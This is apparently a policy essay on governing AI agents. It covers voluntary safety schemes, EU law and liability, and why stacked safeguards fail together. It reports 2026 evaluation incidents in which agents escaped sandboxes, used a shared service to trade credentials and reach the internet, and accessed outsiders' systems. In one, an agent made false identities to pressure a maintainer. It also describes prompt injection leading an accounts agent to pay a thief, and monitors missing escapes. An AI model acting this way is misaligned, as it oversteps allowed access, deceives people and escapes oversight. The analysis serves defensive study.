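SAFE might not record the original theft through the accounts agent. If a planted line leads the agent to pay €18,400 to a thief, the agent has used its own company's payment service and its own credentials, without entering anyone else's system or disclosing anything confidential. Thousands of small companies could suffer this kind of fraud, but SAFE would have no record of it unless it classed the payment as a reportable near miss or widened its list.

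Evidence from the harness may also be less reliable than assumed in the proposal, because plugins can alter a harness. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano told Axios that the harness is the agent's flight recorder, since everything the agent does is visible there, but an investigator would have more reason to trust records that the runtime or payment service keeps outside the agent's reach.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

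SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots confidentially report errors to the US space agency, NASA. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, compares the two in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Accascina once flew through a corner of restricted airspace after another transmission drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and reported it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and no commercial interest in the matter. Prompt filing brought limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

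SAFE has neither feature. Axios notes that SAFE offers no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose damaging facts. A careful lawyer might advise a company to report as little as possible, because the report could help a customer sue. NVIDIA's Julien Soriano said there had been "very little pushback", but agreeing with a draft is easier for a company than handing over the logs of its worst incident.

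Governments could supply the missing incentive to report. *Google cuts patch secrecy as AI outpaces old fix deadlines* (Linford, 2026) reports that a White House panel has recommended a year of liability relief for voluntary, good-faith cybersecurity reporting. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's essay, doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity soon after their models had broken into other organisations. Flores adds that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports it. Outsiders have no comparable way to see what AI agents do, so a company that keeps quiet is less likely to be found out. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

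As of early September, SAFE was still a draft open for comment. That month OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six cases (Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). These reports are useful, but OpenAI decides what they include.

### The other groups and declarations

The three companies missing from the alliance had joined other groups. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and NVIDIA among the coalition's founding members in 2024. The coalition works under OASIS Open, a standards body, and marked its first anniversary with principles for agentic systems, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary*.

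The Linux Foundation started two more projects in June 2026. The Appia Foundation, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is writing open specifications and test criteria for judging whether AI products conform to standards (Linux Foundation, 2026). Akrites coordinates the repair of flaws in widely used open-source software. Its founding members promised engineers, expertise and money, a more tangible commitment than most (Linux Foundation, 2026). Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the backers.

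OpenAI's own contribution in August was an open letter rather than a standing organisation. *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that defenders have limited time before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* counted more than 120 signatories on 28 August, and TechInformed later counted more than 150, including Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face. The letter urges organisations to fix weaknesses, verify the fixes and apply least privilege when they replace systems, and asks AI companies to give poorly funded hospitals and water utilities access and training. These are only requests, so the letter would help a wholesaler only if someone acted on them.

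Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The countries were France, Canada, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway and Bahrain (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents safe AI as a common responsibility. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

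The largest AI developers have willingly joined several cooperative schemes at once, mostly on terms that let each company decide how much to do.

### The case for legal duties

Careful companies are more likely than careless ones to join safety schemes, so a scheme can have excellent members and still leave out the companies that pose most of the danger.

Some of the harm from a badly controlled agent also falls on outsiders. Suppose better controls would cost the wholesaler €10,000 a year and prevent, on average, €6,000 a year in losses to the wholesaler and €20,000 in losses to its suppliers, whose details the agent holds. The controls are worth having because they would save €26,000 in total. But a wholesaler that considers only its own accounts will do without them, because it would save only €6,000. Free code would lower the cost, though probably not to zero, since somebody still has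 to write the policies and answer the approval requests. A law can make the wholesaler or its software supplier take the suppliers' €20,000 in losses into account.

Several security specialists raised versions of this concern when the alliance launched. In *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026), Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam called for agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security thought many new initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments stepped in. Gene Moody of Action1 objected that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls.

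Moody's objection applies to law as well, since a criminal who strips the safeguards out of a downloaded model will not comply with the EU's product rules either. But a legal duty can reach the wholesaler, because it has a registered address, buys software from identifiable suppliers and wants to avoid fines.

### What each lever can do

The main legal and commercial levers bind different people, and most of them leave the accounts agent at least partly uncovered.

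| Lever | Whom it binds | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers and operators of listed high-risk systems, and developers of general-purpose models | For most duties, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; authorities can order high-risk systems off the market |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and distributors of digital products sold in the EU | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the core security duties; withdrawal or recall |
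| China's planned standards | Companies within the scope of the rules that adopt them | Depends on the final rules |
| Procurement rules | Suppliers that want a particular buyer's contract | Loss of the contract, and sometimes damages for false statements |
| Liability suits | Whoever a court holds responsible | Compensation, after the harm |
| Insurance | Companies that want cover | Higher premiums, exclusions or a refused claim |

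The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on AI systems with particular uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Developers of these high-risk systems must build in logging, human oversight and protection against attack. Operators must follow the developers' instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. An agent that pays invoices would normally not count as high-risk, however much money it controls.

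The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that set out how companies can comply. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later. Techzine credits the EU with already influencing the release of new models, citing the watermarks for Fable 5.1.

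**The Cyber Resilience Act** comes closer to covering the accounts agent because it applies to software in general. Its requirement for a secure default configuration applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, whereas SAFE would allow four business days for the first report. But the Act covers a cloud service only if a product needs that service to perform one of its functions, so it may not cover an agent that the wholesaler uses entirely through a website.

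Volunteers who publish free software without a commercial purpose are outside the Act's scope. Foundations that support such software have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that builds the software into a product it sells takes on the manufacturer's duties, which is sensible because the seller chooses the product's default settings.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The effect of these standards will depend on whether they are mandatory or recommended. Companies must meet mandatory national standards, but recommended ones bind a company only if a law or contract invokes them or the company declares that it follows them. A mandatory standard could reach every supplier in a very large market, including developers of many of the leading open-weight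 models.

**Procurement** needs no new law, because buyers can refuse any agent that lacks an enforcement point outside the model. The US Department of Defense has been phasing cybersecurity requirements into its contracts in this way since November 2025, with outside assessments for some suppliers. A contractor that knowingly lies about compliance can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Large buyers can also help small ones, since a supplier that has built a safe version for the government may find it easier to sell that version to everyone. However, the supplier doesn't have to do so, and it may charge more for the safer version.

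**Liability suits** can reach operators who haven't joined any voluntary scheme. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the principle that operators are responsible for their systems extends easily to AI agents.

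The wholesaler might struggle to recover the €18,400 from the agent's seller, because software contracts often cap the seller's liability. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and do not require proof of negligence. But they compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not companies for stolen money.

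**Insurance** makes companies pay now for possible future losses. An insurer can charge less to a company whose AI agent cannot change bank details, or refuse to pay a claim if the company switched off a control it had promised to keep on. Insurers can also decline to cover AI harm. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them exclusions for harm involving generative AI. Exclusions may prompt careful companies to improve their controls, but anyone harmed by a company that doesn't has one less source of compensation.

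### Jensen Huang's objection to early rules

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and not hypothetical harm. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that Huang compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. Huang also calls safety "paramount" and says development should go no faster than it should. Hong notes that fast AI development sells NVIDIA's chips, but a boom in security systems for agents would also sell them.

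The argument is stronger when combined with liability law, which already punishes actual harm without telling engineers how to prevent it. Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had required human approval for every tool call. Companies would have spent money on approval screens, and employees would have learned to click through them. A company that instead expects to pay for accidents can choose a better design as soon as one exists, such as a runtime policy or a payment service that checks the account itself.

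Courts can even require precautions that are not yet customary in an industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for the loss of two barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An operator that ignored a free and effective agent runtime could face the same argument.

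Jensen Huang's supporters can also fairly point to the delay to the AI Act, since legislators set a date before the standards existed and then had to move it.

Liability works only if victims can discover what happened, prove it and collect damages. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability has an advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, while regulation has an advantage when companies could escape a lawsuit or could not pay for the harm they cause. Both conditions can hold at once for AI agents.

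Suppose an agent's operator has assets of €2 million, and a failure would cause €10 million of harm to other people. If the victims have a 30% chance of tracing the harm and winning, the operator's expected payment after a failure is:

0.30 × €2 million = €0.6 million

The operator therefore bears only 6% of the harm and so has little reason to prevent it. Better logs could raise the 30%, and compulsory insurance could raise the €2 million, but a law would probably have to require both.

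The history of cars also supports legal duties. American drivers could buy seat belts as an optional extra in the 1950s, but the federal government made them compulsory equipment in new cars from 1968. The rule served the purpose of a default by putting seat belts in the cars of people who had not asked for them.

Jensen Huang's objection is therefore strongest against rules that dictate a design, such as requiring approval for every tool call. It is much weaker against a duty to ship systems with protective settings switched on, because engineers still choose the design. It is also much weaker against a duty to keep records, because without them a court may never learn what happened.

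### How voluntary standards become legal ones

Legislators often combine the two routes, because they seldom write technical specifications themselves. Under both EU Acts, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but it is the easiest way to comply, because a company that chooses another way has to show for itself that it meets those requirements.

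Open projects are already preparing for legal requirements. The Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, published guides to the Cyber Resilience Act in the second quarter of 2026 (Linux Foundation, *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members*, 2026). Red Hat's asago project maps outside requirements, such as those in the EU AI Act, to the live controls on an agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. Auditors and government buyers could use Appia's test criteria, and lawyers could cite SAFE's recommendations to show that an operator had ignored a known precaution.

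This gives the people who write voluntary standards a good deal of influence over later law. If SAFE's members decide that a fraudulent payment is not an incident, a regulator who borrows their definition will leave out fraudulent payments too. Accascina draws a comparison with ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. Its industry-led design worked quickly, but the dispute over its international legitimacy lasted from 1998 until the US government gave up its special role in 2016. Accascina wants public institutions to help define SAFE's categories before the pilot begins, individual reports to stay confidential, and the lessons to be published.

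A legal duty could change an open tool's defaults. In May 2026, OpenShell by default let an agent start even if file isolation had failed. Anyone may publish free code that behaves that way, but a manufacturer that sells a product containing it in the EU in 2028 will have to justify that setting as a secure default or change it before shipping. If the manufacturer changes it, the wholesaler that buys the product will get the safer setting without needing to know about OpenShell.

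## Whether several layers stop what one layer misses

Default file isolation gives the wholesaler one working layer, but hardly any designers of these systems think one is enough. Sharma and colleagues put imperfect classifiers around a trained model. NVIDIA lists defence in depth among the principles it takes from older security practice, and the Frontier Model Forum describes work on prompt injection at several layers. All of them expect one layer to catch what another misses, which works only if the layers fail on different occasions.

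### Three checks that each miss 10%

Suppose three checks guard against fraudulent changes to suppliers' bank details. One classifier reads incoming emails, another reads the tool calls that the accounts agent proposes, and an employee approves each change. Any of them can stop the fraud, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they miss independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is:

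0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

That is one attack in 1,000, an impressive result from three mediocre checks.

Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a wording that looks to all three like an ordinary notice from a supplier. The common cause alone lets through 3% of attacks, and the remaining misses are still independent:

0.30 × 0.10 + (0.70 × 0.10)³ = 0.03 + 0.000343 ≈ 0.03

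The joint miss rate is now about 3%, thirty times the rate for independent checks. Reliability engineers call the share of misses with a common cause the beta factor, and use it for equipment such as backup pumps in nuclear plants. Even if that share were only 1%, about 0.2% of attacks would get through, twice the rate for independent checks.

False alarms also add up. If three checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

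| Arrangement | Attacks that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 1% |
| Three independent checks, any of which can block | 0.1% | 3% |
| Three checks that share 30% of their misses | 3% | 3% |
| Four checks that share 30% of their misses | 3% | 3.9% |
| Three independent checks, two of which must agree to block | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The fourth check isn't worth adding, because it blocks more genuine invoices and stops almost no additional attacks. Requiring two checks to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but loses most of the protection. In the earlier example of an assistant with 1,000,000 requests, three checks would raise false alerts from 9,999 to about 29,700, while the two-out-of-three rule would cut them to about 300.

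When checks make the same mistakes, together they miss more bad invoices but raise fewer false alarms than they would if their mistakes were independent. If all three checks flag the same odd but genuine invoices, the total false alarm rate stays close to 1%. A stack of near-identical checks can therefore raise few false alarms while protecting the company little better than a single check. An operator who judges stacks by the number of complaints would prefer this one to a stack that protects the company better.

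Checks can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose 90% of fraudulent emails are clumsy and each check misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are skilful and each check misses 91%. The average miss rate is still 10%. But even if the checks err independently on any given email, about 7.5% of these emails get past all three, and nearly all of those are the skilful kind that a competent thief will send.

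Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Across a million tests, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI safeguards often have much more in common than those programs did.

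### What makes AI safeguards fail together

A seller might train both the email classifier and the tool-call classifier from the same open-weight model. They would look like two products, but both would start with that model's blind spots. Different base models can still share training data. If none of the training data includes planted instructions in Finnish, both classifiers may miss them.

A supervisor that reads the same email as the agent can be misled by the same planted text. An employee who checks an email by phoning the number printed in it has the same problem. A supervisor that reads the agent's written reasoning instead of the email may still accept any false claim the agent took from it.

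Fixed rules do not fail on all the same inputs as a language model, but the same administrator often controls both. If the finance manager's account can edit the runtime policy, switch off the classifiers and approve new bank details, a thief with that one password can defeat all three controls. Someone who mistakenly labels a live system as a test system might also loosen every control that relies on that label.

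Some apparent layers also depend on each other to work at all. Many monitors only raise an alert, and then a person has to act. If a monitor catches 90% of attacks and staff act on 80% of its alerts, together they stop 72%, compared with 90% if the monitor could block actions itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case, in which automated monitors flagged faulty training environments and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. As a result, some of the faulty environments stayed in use for longer.

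### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that agents had acted beyond their test environments. All three had been measuring how well models could attack computer systems and had removed some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

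| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Cyber classifiers, production instructions, automatic review and reasoning monitors | Cyber classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring | Cyber classifiers |
| Boundary | A sandbox without direct internet access but with a shared software service | A partner's test environment that should have had no internet access | A sandbox with internet access, which AISI had allowed on purpose |
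| What went wrong | Agents exploited unknown flaws in the shared service | A misconfiguration left the internet open | The sandbox held but did not stop harmful actions online |
| What followed | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server workers and downloaded four private code repositories | Models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in four incidents | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
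| How staff found out | An alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach | A review of old transcripts | An alert about unusual outgoing data |

OpenAI's sandboxes could not reach the internet directly, but they could install software through a package service that could. According to OpenAI's technical report, many sandboxes shared one credential for this service. Agents first used the service to leave messages for one another, then found flaws that let them reach the internet through it.

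The message board also meant that test runs were no longer independent. An agent that found a useful credential could post it for agents working on other tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the activity to impossible or very hard tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Multiplying the risk of one isolated run by the number of runs would not have accounted for this cooperation.

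Forrester, a consultancy, criticises OpenAI's design for treating the sandbox boundary as reliable while running models "explicitly pushed to defeat obstacles". The classifiers, production instructions, automatic reviewer and reasoning monitors could not make up for the boundary's failure because none of them were running in that evaluation, although an architecture diagram would show them as four layers.

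Detection worked on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity and responders traced it to the test and the message board, but on-call staff let the run continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Another team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders responding to the outage did not know about it or grasp its significance.

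Anthropic's three incidents did not require a clever escape. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left internet access open. By the end of August, Anthropic had acknowledged that its protection depended mostly on one layer, the correct setup of the test environment.

The models still had their safety training, which should have been a second layer. But the prompt falsely told them they had no internet access, and some of them used this to explain away signs that they were attacking real companies. The mistaken belief behind that claim had also left the boundary unguarded.

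Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but its later assessment is more critical. When researchers edited the record of Claude Mythos 5's attack to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still went ahead until the evidence was unambiguous. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident. A larger search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar severity.

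In AISI's test, the agents never broke out of the sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created several false identities, posing as independent supporters, to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer looked at the code and refused it.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

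The incidents are evidence of how one decision or false assumption can remove several layers of safeguards at once. They do not show how often every layer in a complete set would miss the same problem, because the testers had removed so many of the safeguards.

### Replaying the incidents with other safeguards

Both companies later checked whether the missing safeguards would have helped. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. A separate model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

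These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so a new kind of attack would be a fairer test. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted decisively in June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic's replay comes closer to showing how different safeguards fail together. The cyber classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers for autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor relied on the model's reasoning and treated the environment as a simulation in which nobody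 was being harmed.

That miss is a clear example of a supervisor inheriting the agent's mistake. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research that points to the same weakness when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. However, three incidents are too few to measure how much the monitors' misses overlap, because two monitors that each missed one incident at random would miss the same one a third of the time.

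Anthropic also had other Claude models continue the agent's work from points just before the original models did harm. In the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 stopped every time. In the incident involving an internal research model, Opus 5 and the research model itself almost never stopped, while the older Opus 4.6 stopped about 85% of the time. A second opinion from Opus 5, though newer, would probably have added little in that case. The comparison is only suggestive, because each model continued the work for one turn and did not review it as a supervisor.

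AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) found that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, though it did not test guardrails.

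### Whether NVIDIA's platform would have stopped the breach

Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia releases AI safety software it says could have stopped Hugging Face*, reports NVIDIA's claim that its tools would have stopped the attack. TechSpot reports a more careful claim from NVIDIA executive Justin Boitano, who said the platform could have stopped the attack if frontier labs had used it during early evaluations. NVIDIA has an interest in these claims because it sells the platform and paid $13 billion for Hugging Face.

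The claim is plausible in several respects. OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime, can keep real credentials away from agents, and a rule that allowed only downloads from the package service would probably have blocked many of the messages. Sentry, the watchdog on separate hardware, could keep working after agents took over the server. Automatic quarantine could have stopped the June run without waiting for on-call staff to decide.

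But the agents needed the package service for their work, so OpenShell's policy would have had to allow it. They reached the internet through flaws in that approved service. Trend Micro had raised a similar concern in March about harmful traffic to approved destinations. OpenAI had restricted requests to the service in early July, but the agents found another way out almost immediately. A stricter policy might have worked, but someone would have had to anticipate the route or remove the service's internet access.

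NVIDIA would call such a route "an architectural defect" because its design rules require every action that changes the outside world to pass through enforcement. The rule is good, but installing OpenShell around the agent would not be enough to meet it, because the lab would also have to put the package service behind the boundary.

Agents also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. As of June, OpenShell's supervisor ran inside each sandbox, and Red Hat had found that OpenShell did not block an attack on a kernel flaw. Sentry would have been more likely to survive, but it would have had to distinguish an escape from the hacking that the test permitted. If it reacted to every suspicious action, the lab could not complete the test and might turn Sentry off.

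*エージェントは「スイスチーズ」の穴を抜けた NVIDIAの新基盤への期待と限界* (2026), a column in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, also discusses the limits of NVIDIA's platform and describes agents slipping through the holes in "Swiss cheese". In this common model of accidents, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Two safeguards that trust the same package service tend to have holes in the same places.

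On this evidence, the platform might well have made the attack slower, smaller or easier to stop, but NVIDIA has not shown that it would have prevented the attack. To find out, an outside team would have to rebuild the environment on an isolated network, with the flaws still in the package service, and let live agents try to escape with the platform on and off. Replaying the recorded commands would not be enough, because agents that found one route closed in July looked for another. The team should also count how many legitimate tasks the agents complete, since a platform that blocks the package service entirely could prevent the escape by making the test impossible.

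### Finding layers that fail separately

Layers are closest to independent when they use different evidence, work in different ways and are controlled by different administrators. A designer can compare possible pairs of layers by asking what single event would defeat both.

| Pair | An event that could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Two classifiers built on the same model | One unusual wording |
| An agent and a supervisor that reads its reasoning | One false belief that sounds convincing |
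| A runtime policy and a payment limit with the same administrator | One stolen password or mistaken setting |
| An email classifier and a payment service that checks its own records, with separate administrators | False bank details that entered the records before the attack |

The last pair is the best of these for the accounts agent. The classifier checks the email's wording, while the payment service doesn't use the email and compares the account with one already on file. Calling a number that the company recorded years ago would add a check by a person using another source of evidence, but it would protect much less if the agent can edit the phone numbers.

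The same reasoning favours combining limits outside the agent with safeguards that analyse language. A persuasive email may get past a classifier, but its wording doesn't affect a runtime rule. OpenAI is now adding separate network controls around each high-risk sandbox and around the wider computing cluster. This should help if one fails, but a shared administrator or a trusted service that both allow could undo the benefit.

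Designers can measure how much the layers overlap by running the same attacks through every layer and recording each verdict, even when an earlier layer has blocked the attack. In normal operation, an early block hides whether the later layers would also have stopped the attack.

Suppose the email classifier misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks. If the tool-call classifier has the same 10% miss rate and fails independently, it should miss about 10 of those 100. If 30% of each classifier's misses have a common cause, it should miss about 35:

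(0.03 + 0.07²) ÷ 0.10 = 0.349

A test of this size could easily distinguish 10 from 35, provided that the attacks were not all rewordings of a few originals. Anthropic's 2025 study includes part of this measurement. Adding the output classifier cut successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%, so about a quarter of the attacks that passed the input classifier also passed the output classifier. Comparing that quarter with the output classifier's miss rate on all the attacks would help show whether the two classifiers tend to miss the same ones.

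The Frontier Model Forum says many agent-security problems still lack standard benchmarks, but there is plenty of material for building one. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved problematically. The labs could test each safeguard separately on these incidents and publish how much the results overlap without revealing the attack methods.

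Judging the safeguards by known incidents would probably make them look too good, because investigators are more likely to find attacks that some monitor can detect. The decisive measurement is therefore the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that get past every layer, when outside testers who know about all the layers try to beat them with new attacks. The results should also include the share of harmless tasks that the layers together block. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes.

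## How widely earlier open safety frameworks were adopted

A set of safety layers protects only the companies that run it, however few attacks get past it. NVIDIA's case for a common safety layer draws on the history of the web. NVIDIA recalls that in the 1990s a website could run code on a visitor's machine, steal information or plant a virus. Developers responded with encrypted connections, the lock icon and browsers that isolate each page in a sandbox. NVIDIA argues that the web became safe because browsers stopped trusting page code, and that promises of good behaviour from web developers would never have been enough. It describes OpenShell as the "browser tab model applied to agents".

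NVIDIA oversimplifies this history a little when it credits the trust layer with making Amazon and Google possible, because Google's Chrome browser introduced sandboxed tabs only in 2008, thirteen years after Amazon opened. NVIDIA also groups sandboxing with encryption, though the two spread very differently. Browser makers could ship sandboxing in an update without any help from websites, while encryption required action from the owner or host of every site.

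Whether a good open framework spreads by itself depends on who can set the default, what adoption costs, who gains and how many people use it. The number of users is easy to misjudge because a company can sign a pledge without installing anything, download code it never runs, or install a control and set it up badly.

### Web encryption

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. Most site owners used to have to buy certificates, and installing them was fiddly. Let's Encrypt, a project of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the site's server can request and renew them automatically.

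Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Firefox data from ISRG (2025) show a worldwide rise from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years. ISRG's director, Aas (2025), gives a starting figure of 39% in *A Note from our Executive Director*, so the baseline is uncertain, although HTTPS use clearly rose.

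Let's Encrypt now issues ten million certificates on some days. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs it, considers this only an indirect measure of success, since certificates expire and a site that renews every 60 days gets about six a year. ISRG prefers to count encrypted connections, and measuring actual use in this way is the right choice for any safety framework that can do it.

Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites for small businesses, helped spread free certificates by building Let's Encrypt into their services, so a shop owner could get encryption without knowing what a certificate was. Browser makers also pressed sites to adopt HTTPS. According to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), Chrome labelled HTTP sites "Not Secure" in 2018, began trying HTTPS first for addresses typed into its address bar in 2021, and in 2022 offered an optional setting that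 warned users before they opened an insecure site.

Chrome turned that warning on for all users only in October 2026, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. The older label appeared after the connection, when an attacker might already have seen or changed the data, and many users never noticed it. The strongest default arrived eleven years after the first free certificate and well after most of the growth in HTTPS use. In 2015 the same warning would have interrupted more than half of all page visits.

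Although only about one visit in 50 still used HTTP, Google tried to keep the warning from annoying users. Chrome does not repeatedly warn people about an insecure site they visit regularly, and by default it does not warn about private addresses, such as a home router's, for which certificates are hard to obtain. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

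HTTPS also had favourable economics, because the site owners who had to adopt it received much of the benefit. Once certificates were free and automatic, a site owner could remove the browser's embarrassing "Not secure" label at very little cost, and visitors got privacy.

TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts HTTPS at 98.60% of web requests from people and 87.80% of those from bots. Bots don't see warning screens, which may explain part of the gap, although some bots also deliberately probe old addresses. Neither figure measures how safe browsing is, because a thief can get a certificate for a fake bank site as easily as a bank can for its real one, and connections to both sites will be encrypted.

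### DNSSEC, the slow counterpart

Before a browser connects to a site, it asks the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate the site's name into a numerical address. An attacker who forges the answer can send the visitor to a different address. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers so that a resolver, the server that looks up addresses on a user's behalf, can detect forgeries. Engineers published the standard in 1997, two years after Netscape released the encryption system that became the basis of HTTPS.

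The network researcher Geoff Huston writes in APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), "And then nothing happened." Lewis (2024) notes in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* that free open-source tools were available and that registries, the organisations that run domains such as .com, had even offered financial incentives, so price was not the obstacle.

Huston blames DNSSEC's low adoption on the fact that the people who do the work aren't the ones who benefit. Everyone who runs a part of the naming system has to do extra work, but an application usually can't tell whether anyone checked the signature, so it has to confirm the site's identity itself, which HTTPS already does. Many site owners who skip DNSSEC are making a reasonable choice, since it adds only modest protection to what they have.

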